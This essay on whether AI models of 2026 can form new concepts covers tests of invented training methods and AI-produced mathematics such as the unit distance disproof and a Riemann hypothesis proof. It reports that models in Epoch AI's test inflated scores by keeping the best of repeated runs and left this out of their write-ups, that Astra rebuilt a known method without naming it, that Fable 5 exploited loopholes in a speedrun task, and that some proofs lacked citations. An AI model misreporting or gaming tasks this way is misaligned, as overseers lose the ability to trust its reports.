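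By 1911 physicists had many of the ideas needed for general relativity. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had noticed two years later that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry, and mathematicians had been studying curved spaces for half a century. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's law predicted, so a model trained on the texts available in 1911 could check its own theory against that discrepancy. But nobody had described gravity as the curvature of spacetime or found equations for it. Doing so is close to what mathematicians call theory building, and if the argument that human data sets a ceiling is right, the model should not be able to do it.

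Researchers have begun to train language models only on old texts, though mostly for other purposes. In late 2025, economists and historians announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Each has 4 billion weights and was trained on about 80 billion tokens. The 1913 version answers questions as if the First World War had never happened. A larger model called talkie followed in 2026. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on about 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Given a few examples, it could write some very short programs in Python, a programming language that appeared 60 years after the model's cutoff. This is a modest sign that such a model can pick up an unfamiliar idea, though the examples supplied most of it. Neither team announced that its model had made a discovery comparable to general relativity.

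The test is difficult to run properly because later knowledge leaks into old texts. A library may record a book's original date but scan a reprint with a modern introduction, or it may have the wrong date. Talkie's developers filtered its training data and still found that it knew about some later events. A single article that mentions the sun bending starlight could ruin the 1911 test. Leaks can also occur after the main training, for example if developers use a modern model to teach the old one to hold a conversation. The wording of a question can also reveal much of the theory, for example by asking whether gravity might be a property of spacetime.

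A small corpus causes the opposite problem, because a model may fail for reasons unrelated to originality. Even a small modern model like OLMo-7B trained on roughly ten times as many tokens as talkie and 30 times as many as each version of Ranke-4B. Much of the old text also comes from scans with many misread words. Models of this size cannot do original physics even when trained on modern text, so their failure to find relativity is weak evidence about whether deep learning could. A better first test might use a smaller discovery and compare the model trained on old text with one of the same size trained on the same amount of modern text.

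### Inventing a training method

AI research allows a similar test of the strongest models, because people keep inventing methods after the models' training data ends. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), but no internet access.

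If the existing method scores $B$, SDPO scores $H$ and the model's own method scores $A$, the model has achieved this share of the human gain:

$$\frac{A - B}{H - B}$$

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its method slowed training considerably, and at equal training time the part that followed the rules achieved only 15%. Sol seems to have made even this improvement by copying earlier methods it had access to. Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2% in the full report, which has the same title, and the summary describes Fable 5's technique as failing to improve performance.

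Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the best scores, which makes a useless method look helpful. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, for instance, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. Both models acknowledged in their reasoning that the repeats would inflate the scores, but Sol left them out of its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

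Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It had searched the code it was given for the term "SDPO", but did not name the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the score that SDPO's inventors had reached.

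These later results no longer test invention. Every test of this kind is useful only briefly, because the answer may be in a new model's training data within months, and a high score could then reflect memory. Benchmarks based on published work have this problem from the start. For example, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five conference papers, removed the proposed method from each and tested whether agents could beat the remaining baselines. A model trained on one of the papers could use the published method instead of inventing one.

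### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by choosing questions whose answers were not yet public. They worked with the researchers behind two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the "personas" of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for running costs and additional money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

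The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from a repair to the software that ran them. They searched the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They found the experiments badly chosen, the conclusions unsupported and the writing very hard to follow.

The agents started well, and both reviewers said that the first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. But the agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the other question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a different solution in the remaining 110. Instead it wrote a paper arguing that the approach could not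 work, a conclusion one reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, although both had spent less than half of the $3,000.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way but used up its money in just over two days. The evidence covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering. The agents also had to submit something, even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias. The papers seem to have been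 weak enough that none of this would change the verdict.

### Ideas, judgement and compute

A lack of compute probably explains little of the failure in the Kirgis study. The original authors had months and used far more GPU time, but they had helped set a budget they thought would be enough for a single question. The Opus agents left most of their money unspent, and the reviewers objected more to the choice of experiments than to their number. Compute may have mattered more in Epoch AI's test, where the models could find out whether a training method worked only by doing a training run.

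A lack of ideas also doesn't fully explain why the models fell short, since Fable 5 did so even when it had the human idea. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may explain part of the shortfall and makes its score a poor guide to what deep learning can produce. But GPT-6 Astra also fell short of SDPO, even though it apparently knew the method.

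Weak judgement is the explanation for the agents' shortcomings that best fits the evidence. The agents could propose reasonable hypotheses and run experiments, but they misjudged which failures were final, which criticisms mattered and when a result was worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get stuck on an early conclusion.

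Judgement and concepts are hard to separate. A Go program with a good network can ignore most possible moves, and an experienced researcher can ignore most possible experiments. The researcher may rely on distinctions that rarely appear in papers, such as the difference between an idea that failed and an idea that was badly tested. If agents lack these distinctions, their concepts are below the human level, and a list of their hypotheses would not show this. More training on long projects might supply the distinctions, though good research is harder to reward than a correct answer to a math problem.

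Agents do much better when a program can measure success. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents without internet access try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Fable 5 and Opus 5 performed far better than the other models, but no agent produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled ones in the literature. In a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 improved on the best existing solution, which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not do, and that Fable 5 also exploited loopholes in the task.

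Agents that mainly use existing concepts can speed up research a great deal without forming a new theory. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, describes an investigation by METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration.

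This is how the speed-only view describes AI, but the failed tests are not strong evidence for it. The view predicts that AI will reach the human level of concepts and then surpass people only through speed and compute. A model that cannot find SDPO has not reached that level on the task, so the test does not show whether it would stop there. AlphaGo Zero also played worse than beginners at first, and its games from that stage would have been a poor guide to its later ones.

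If a future model matched SDPO without having seen it, it would have found a concept that people already had, but without learning it from them. There is no obvious reason why a system that can do this should find only ideas that people have already had. Epoch AI's scale also has no upper limit, so a method that gained twice as much as SDPO would score 200%. Researchers could then examine whether the extra gain came from better tuning or from an idea that was new to them.

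## Mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

In 2026 AI models solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and experts could read the proofs to see which ideas were new. A proof is easier to judge than a new training method, because a reader can check whether each step follows, while an agent that invents a training method may need an expensive experiment to find out whether it works.

Many of the early successes came from a website where Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists more than 1,200 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, a team led by Google DeepMind reported in January that it had run the company's Gemini model on 700 of them, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported that its agent had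 solved nine of 353 problems, at a few hundred dollars each.

Erdős problem 1196, solved that spring, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years when Liam Price, an amateur, gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro. The model's proof was unusually elegant and took less than a page. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, explains in an interview (Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*) that the model combined a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state, with a well-known function from number theory. He thinks a specialist who heard only that much would have known how to continue.

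### The unit distance conjecture

The first result to draw wide attention from mathematicians came on May 20, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture from 1946. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics.

Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$, because each point has four nearest neighbors. A finer grid does better. In a grid with spacing 1, a point has 12 others at distance 5, since $3^2+4^2=5^2$ as well as $5^2+0^2=5^2$. If the grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, and there are about $6n$ pairs. At distance 65 a point has 36 partners, which gives about $18n$. By choosing better distances as the grid grew, Erdős reached

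$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

Algebraic number theory was already present in Erdős's grid. The point $(a, b)$ can be written as $a+bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1, and numbers of this kind with whole $a$ and $b$ are called Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes split into two factors among them, such as $5=(2+i)(2-i)$. Dividing one factor by the other gives

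$$\frac{2+i}{2-i} = \frac{3+4i}{5}$$

which has length exactly 1 and is therefore a possible step between two points. The primes 13 and 17 split too, and each further prime of this kind triples the number of steps. But it also requires a finer grid with more points, so the gain stays small.

The model got more steps by changing the number system. A number field extends the fractions by adding solutions of polynomial equations, and its degree measures how much has been added. Adding $i$ gives a field of degree 2. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof, which runs roughly as follows:

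1. Take a sequence of number fields whose degree, $2f$, grows without limit while their complexity stays bounded in a certain sense. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that such sequences, called infinite class field towers, exist.
2. Choose one prime that splits as far as possible in all of them. In the field of degree $2f$, it breaks into $f$ pairs of matching factors. If each pair offers $k+1$ choices, there are $(k+1)^f$ combinations.
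3. Not every combination corresponds to an actual number. The combinations fall into classes, and comparing those within the largest class gives numbers of length 1. There are at most $r^{2f}$ classes, where $r$ does not depend on the field, so this gives at least $\left((k+1)/r^2\right)^f$ steps. A large enough $k$ makes this grow as fast as the proof requires.
4. Collect the field's points from a bounded region of a space with $2f$ dimensions, and project them onto the plane. This gives $n \le A^f$ points and, apart from a factor of two, at least $(AB)^f$ pairs, for some constants $A$ and $B$ greater than 1.

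Since $A^f$ is at least $n$, the number of pairs is at least about

$$n^{1+\log B/\log A}$$

and the extra term no longer shrinks. In one worked example it is only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, but any fixed positive number disproves the conjecture. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon raised it to 0.014.

### Known ingredients in a new combination

Almost everything in this proof was already in the literature. Alon and colleagues trace the argument about classes to an idea that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had recorded. They also note that Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built towers with stronger properties than the proof requires. Other mathematicians had used such towers to design codes and pack spheres. The new idea was to let the degree grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

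Sawin explains why this was easy to miss. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to fix a single, more complicated field and take more and more of its points. Every choice of field gives exactly Erdős's bound, so the result gives no reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail.

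Another contributor, Melanie Matchett Wood, proposes something close to the test for the speed-only view. She believes the experts who studied the AI's proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same amount of time looking for one. But nobody had a reason to assemble them, and they would probably not have agreed to work on it. If she is right, people with enough time and colleagues could have matched the AI using concepts they already had. However, her imagined group already knows to look for a counterexample, which most experts would have thought a waste of time.

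The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure what such knowledge is worth. He defines the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits to write down and the expert then needs time $t$, the cost is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possible ones. Each extra bit doubles the search, so searching can replace short hints but not long ones.

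For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. That takes one bit, but Gowers thinks it should count for more because he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. Another general hint would lead the expert to generalize Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested adding a hint to use fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short. Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem about distances introduced several surprising ideas, and Gowers thinks it would have required a much longer list.

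A public model soon found the same disproof with very little help. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes how the mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to do this. Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas and then asked it to develop one of them. These prompts gave the model the first hint on Gowers's list, but it came up with the rest of the idea itself. The internal model's advance over the public one may have been largely that it didn't need that hint.

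People also learned the idea quickly. Within about a week, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove another famous conjecture of Erdős for real numbers. The sum-product conjecture is that adding pairs of numbers from a set must produce many different results, or else multiplying them must. The numbers from 1 to 10 have 19 different sums and 42 different products, while the first ten powers of two have 55 sums and 19 products. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than the conjecture allows. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers.

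The unit distance result is mostly a new use of existing concepts, although the reuse of its idea makes that idea look like a teachable new concept. Arul Shankar, another contributor to the companion paper, notes that some number theorists often fix a prime and vary the field, though they less often let the degree grow. They had the concept but did not know that it applied to points in the plane.

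### The ten results of August

Results came faster in the summer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for more than 50 years. It did so after its users told it not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had Claude Fable disprove the long-standing Jacobian conjecture. On August 1 OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, its next major model. Each came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that the tokens used to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at Sol's public price.

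One of the ten showed that non-sofic groups exist. A group is a collection of reversible operations, such as rotations, that can be performed one after another. It is sofic if shuffles of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of it as accurately as one likes. Every group that anyone had fully analyzed was sofic, but nobody could prove that all groups are. Astra constructed a group that is not sofic, and Sol and Fable, working in their ordinary chat interfaces, have since also proved that such groups exist.

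Another of the results extended the work of Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, so he was well placed to judge it. It concerns games in which two players answer a referee's questions. The players cannot communicate, but they may share entangled quantum particles. The problem is to determine how likely they are to win many games played at the same time if they cannot be sure of winning one. The probabilities do not simply multiply, because the players can coordinate their answers across games. In 2016 Yuen proved that the chance of winning all the games falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of games. Astra proved that it falls exponentially. With 100 games, an inverse power such as $1/100$ is 1%, while an exponential such as $0.9^{100}$ is less than 0.003%.

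Yuen says the proof starts where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his method with techniques that specialists in neighboring fields probably know. In the published account of its reasoning, the model then jumps to the right mathematical object without explaining why anyone would try it. Yuen thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon and still not understand that choice. His reaction is consistent with the model having combined known techniques in a new way, but the jump may also reflect a way of seeing the problem that the model used and did not describe.

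According to Scientific American, other experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. The missing citations are a serious fault, and they make the proofs look more original than they are.

Alpöge then gave the ten problems to Fable with a general prompt and no internet access, and it solved five within 24 hours. The two models found basically the same argument for only one of these, so several of the problems apparently had more than one solution that a model could find. This would be expected if mathematicians had neglected many solvable problems, and it suggests that Astra did not need a rare insight for each.

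### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families, each with a main result and related papers. A single unreleased model had produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts and corrected 14 others.

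A typical result took only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at one to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The standard prompt included an instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions two exceptions to the standard procedure: work on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture.

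The October release weakens the explanation that the earlier successes came from luck. Gowers had felt relieved that the unit distance result was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Only 78 of the 372 results in the October release were counterexamples. Most were general proofs, which a lucky guess is much less likely to produce.

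Many of the results came with complete proofs in Lean. Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 problems, or about a third. Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not whether its ideas are new. Experts have to read the papers to judge that. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found a paper on a favorite problem unintelligible. Bad writing is a more likely cause than alien concepts, since experts could follow the better-written proofs.

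OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, and it has not said which problems the model failed to solve. Those failures might be the most informative part of the experiment, because they could show whether the model solved the problems that needed a new connection but failed on those that seemed to need a new theory. The speed-only view would have good support if that pattern appeared and much weaker support if it didn't.

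Many mathematicians also objected to treating open problems as a benchmark. In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Afterward, 28 Fields medalists warned in an open letter that this practice could close lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Peter Woit argues in *Slopocalypse* that solved problems are only a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI pursued the proxy. These objections are a good reason not to measure conceptual progress by the number of solutions.

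### Quasi-Riemann and Unique Games

Experts have commented on the ideas behind only some of the October results. Leech and colleagues describe the proofs about the zeta function and about Hilbert's tenth problem. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, assessed the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem she had worked on for years.

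| Result | Where the problem stood | What was new in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | Nobody could exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width | A new sieve, and a way to make two existing methods work together |
| No algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions | The answer for whole numbers dates from 1970, but nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions in the required way | An argument that avoids defining them |
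| The Unique Games Conjecture is true | Open since 2002 | A completely new construction |

The zeta function is a formula whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the center line, at 1/2. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Claude proved it in November. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region near the edge of the strip that became narrower higher up. OpenAI's model excluded zeros with real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. This kind of result, called a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, means that the usual estimate of the number of primes below $x$ is off by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. For $x = 10^{24}$ that is about $10^{21}$,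 compared with about $10^{12}$ under the full hypothesis.

Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, reports that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, said a human would have received an instant Fields Medal for the work. But Leech and colleagues put "nothing much", followed by a question mark, under originality. The work's 199-page paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. kwnorton, in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, adds that techniques of Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł contributed to the work, which includes a second manuscript with a weaker boundary of 11/12.

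"Nothing much" seems too harsh. A sieve is a way of counting numbers by removing those with unwanted factors, and a new sieve is a tool that others may be able to use. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whose digest of the October results Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Experts evidently misjudged what the known methods could do. The model proved the result, but mostly with ideas that earlier mathematicians would recognize.

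The Unique Games proof is better evidence of a new concept. The problem can be pictured as a large set of clocks and a list of rules such as "clock B is three hours ahead of clock A". If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by setting one clock and following the rules from there. If only 99% can hold, this method fails, because a single bad rule can make every clock set after it wrong. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that, if the clocks have enough hours, even telling such a list from one where at most 1% of the rules can hold is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture implies that, for many practical problems, no fast method can beat the best approximations already known unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

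Proving a conjecture like this requires a construction that turns every case of a problem known to be hard into a list of such rules. Researchers had tried many constructions over two decades. Moshkovitz knew these attempts and had spent much of her career on them, so her judgement that the model's construction was completely new carries weight. If researchers can adapt it to other problems, it will be a clear case of an AI producing a new concept that can be taught. For now the evidence is one expert's early assessment.

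### The backlog of unconnected ideas

Defenders of the speed-only view can attribute most of the year's other results to a backlog of useful connections between distant fields that nobody had noticed. Mathematicians have produced far more ideas than any one of them can know, and just 1,000 ideas form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A specialist may know a few dozen of those ideas well, while a language model is trained on text covering all of them, can work without breaks and can run in as many copies as its developers will pay for.

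Bloom attributes the unit distance result to "superhuman levels of patience" and knowledge of a vast range of techniques. Daniel Litt, another contributor to the companion paper, points out that people choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from working through whole lists of problems. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who does not consider such models smarter than mathematicians and compares them to the software that lets architects design more daring buildings.

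The success rates and the importance of encouragement both fit this account. DeepMind's agent solved about 3% of its Erdős problems, and OpenAI's October model produced results on about 9% of a different list. Price and a friend, Kevin Barreto, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problem as easier. A model that succeeds once the prompt implies that a solution exists probably had the necessary concepts already, much as a base model may be capable of a solution that it produces only after hundreds of attempts.

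In the interview, Sanderson finds it strange that models with such wide knowledge took so long to start making these connections. He suspects that the way they produce text discourages it, since a link to a distant field is almost by definition an unlikely next step. He expects many more connections over the next few years. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, adds that developers can apply whatever level of ability models reach to every problem at once, whereas a human genius has time to make only a few connections in a lifetime.

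### Choosing the right combination

Patience and wide reading do not explain how a model chooses which ideas to combine. If it takes 10,000 tokens to find out whether a combination is promising, then 20 million tokens, the higher estimate for an October result, would be enough to check only 2,000 of the roughly 500,000 pairs among 1,000 ideas. The model must have ignored almost all the pairs without trying them, as a strong Go network ignores most moves. Shankar saw something similar in the model's reasoning about unit distances. It went quickly through a wide range of ideas until it reached the crucial one, then worked out the proof methodically. He concluded that such models can have "original ingenious ideas".

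The unit distance construction also required many choices, such as how large to make the primes and how many of them should split. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious once it is complete. But good judgement about combinations does not refute the speed-only view, because mathematicians have it too. A model with an expert's judgement and far wider knowledge could have produced most of these results. Refuting the view would require showing that the model chose better than an expert who knew the same literature, and nobody has made that comparison.

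A second objection is that human breakthroughs also often combine old ideas. Patel's example is general relativity, which joined special relativity to the geometry of curved spaces. If new combinations of old ideas count only as speed, few human discoveries would count as conceptual. A fairer standard is whether people can think with the combination as a single idea, as physicists now do with curved spacetime. The unit distance construction may be starting to play a similar, smaller role, since mathematicians reused it within days.

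Sanderson's main historical example shows how a new concept can matter more than the theorem it helps to prove. For centuries mathematicians looked for a formula that solves fifth-degree equations, as the quadratic formula solves second-degree ones. In the 18th century Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the known formulas depended on symmetry. The 24 ways to rearrange the letters in $ab+cd$ produce only three different expressions, which makes it possible to reduce a fourth-degree equation to a third-degree one. Lagrange did not solve the fifth-degree problem, but he found the right question, which was whether an expression in five letters could take only three or four values. There seemed to be no such expression.

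About 50 years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists. Évariste Galois, working on the same problem, began to study the symmetries themselves, which led to the theory of groups. Abel had already settled the famous question, so a judge who rewarded only solved problems would have given Galois little credit. The Paris academy rejected his papers. Joseph Liouville saw their value about 20 years later, and Camille Jordan gave the theory something like its modern form about 20 years after that. In the 20th century physicists used groups to predict the existence of quarks.

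AI models in 2026 worked under conditions that favored results like Abel's. OpenAI asked for solutions to stated problems, and a finished proof counted as success whether or not it contained an idea worth keeping. Some proofs may contain such an idea, as the Unique Games construction perhaps does, but recognizing it can take much longer than checking the proof. Leech and colleagues published their verdicts four days after the release, while reviewers who had years to read Galois still missed what was new in his work. An early verdict of "nothing much" is therefore weak evidence that a proof contains no new concept.

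## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Many mathematicians had expected the Riemann hypothesis to need new theory, so its proof in November by Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge is harder for the speed-only view to explain than most of the year's other mathematical results. Either the two created new concepts to prove it, or people already had the concepts they needed for the most famous open problem in mathematics.

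### What the hypothesis says about prime numbers

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann was studying how many prime numbers there are below a given number $x$. Carl Friedrich Gauss had already found a good estimate. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, compares it with the true count below one million: the formula gives about 78,627 primes, and there are 78,498. Riemann studied such errors with the zeta function, which is both a sum over all whole numbers and a product over the primes:

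$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots = \prod_{p \text{ prime}} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}$$

These formulas work when the real part of $s$ is above 1, and Riemann extended the function to the other complex numbers. Each relevant zero of the extended function adds a wave to the error in Gauss's estimate. If the zero has real part $\beta$, the wave grows roughly like $x^\beta$. The zeros lie symmetrically about 1/2, so the error is smallest if they all have real part exactly 1/2, which is what Riemann proposed. It follows that for every $x$ above 2,657 the error is less than

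$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

For the first trillion numbers, this limit is about 1.1 million. The actual error is only 38,262 out of about 37.6 billion primes, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026).

### Why mathematicians expected new theory

Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who told Patel in March that people value problems like this one partly because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created". Otherwise, Tao said, a proof would need a new connection between unconnected areas. Only a new type of mathematics would clearly count against the speed-only view, since a model that knows both areas could connect them using existing concepts.

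Mathematicians use "theory building" to mean creating new definitions and frameworks, as opposed to solving problems with existing ones. Hindustan Times gives the example of negative numbers. Before anyone had that concept, nobody could subtract three from two, however skilled they were at arithmetic.

A famous problem can inspire a theory that turns out not to be needed to solve it. Mathematicians have long studied a simpler version of the hypothesis, about equations in finite number systems such as clock arithmetic with a prime number of hours. In the 1940s André Weil proved this version for curves, and rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry to do so. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved many of the same cases with little more than polynomials. Weil's theory was arguably still more valuable than the theorem, because later mathematicians used it for many other purposes.

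The proof also came sooner than experts expected. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a group of expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium Prize problems would be solved by the end of 2026. But these forecasts are weak evidence that the proof needed new theory, since experts had also underestimated existing methods in October, when OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

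### The failed attempt in the summer

Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* describes how Claude had already tried more than 600 approaches to the problem and failed. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic had given it to an unreleased version of the model in late July. Encouragement had helped other models with open problems, but when Sumner urged Claude to have faith in its abilities, it replied that it could not fix the problem "by believing harder".

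They settled for a related question: what share of the zeros can be shown to lie on the center line? Mathematicians had known since 1989 that at least 40% do, and Claude raised the proven share to at least 67.25%. The result is not a partial proof of the hypothesis, because some zeros could still be off the line even if almost all are on it.

The idea came from one of the copies of Claude working on the problem. According to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), another copy had told it to develop a way to bound the number of zeros off the line. When that approach failed, the first copy used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. The session took about three and a half hours. James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford who works on prime numbers, was more impressed by the new ideas in the proof than by the percentage.

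Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine, gave up on Claude's paper after a couple of hours because it was too complicated and "not human". He turned to the published articles Claude had drawn on and noticed that an extra constraint on the equations made much of the mathematics unnecessary. His own, far simpler proof gave the same 67.25%. It also showed that at most 11% of the zeros are both off the line and repeated, and gave him ideas for related problems.

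A proof that seems inhuman may therefore only be a poor route to something people can understand. Lamzouri showed that a person could get the same result, and more, with a concept that Claude had missed. But he found a different argument instead of translating Claude's, so his success doesn't show that every idea in Claude's proof was teachable.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge had wanted to prove the hypothesis since he was a student. His timeline of the work with Claude starts on October 6 with a "Stepanov determinant" and ends on November 16 with "GRH", short for the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The generalized version that they proved also covers functions that describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

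They started from Stepanov's 1969 method, which limits how many solutions an equation can have. The method constructs a polynomial that has a root at every solution but isn't zero everywhere. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ roots, counting repeated ones. If each of the $N$ solutions is a root repeated $m$ times, then

$$N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

If a polynomial has degree 1,050 and each root is repeated ten times, for example, there can be at most 105 solutions. Stepanov used derivatives, a tool from calculus, to show that the number of repetitions, called the multiplicity, was high. Whole numbers have no obvious derivatives, so the method had no obvious counterpart for the original hypothesis.

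Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another, and number theorists have used such lifts for decades. The chain is extremely long, and Alpöge expects this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". To bound a sum over primes of length $X$, the proof uses about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or a thousand if $X$ is a million.

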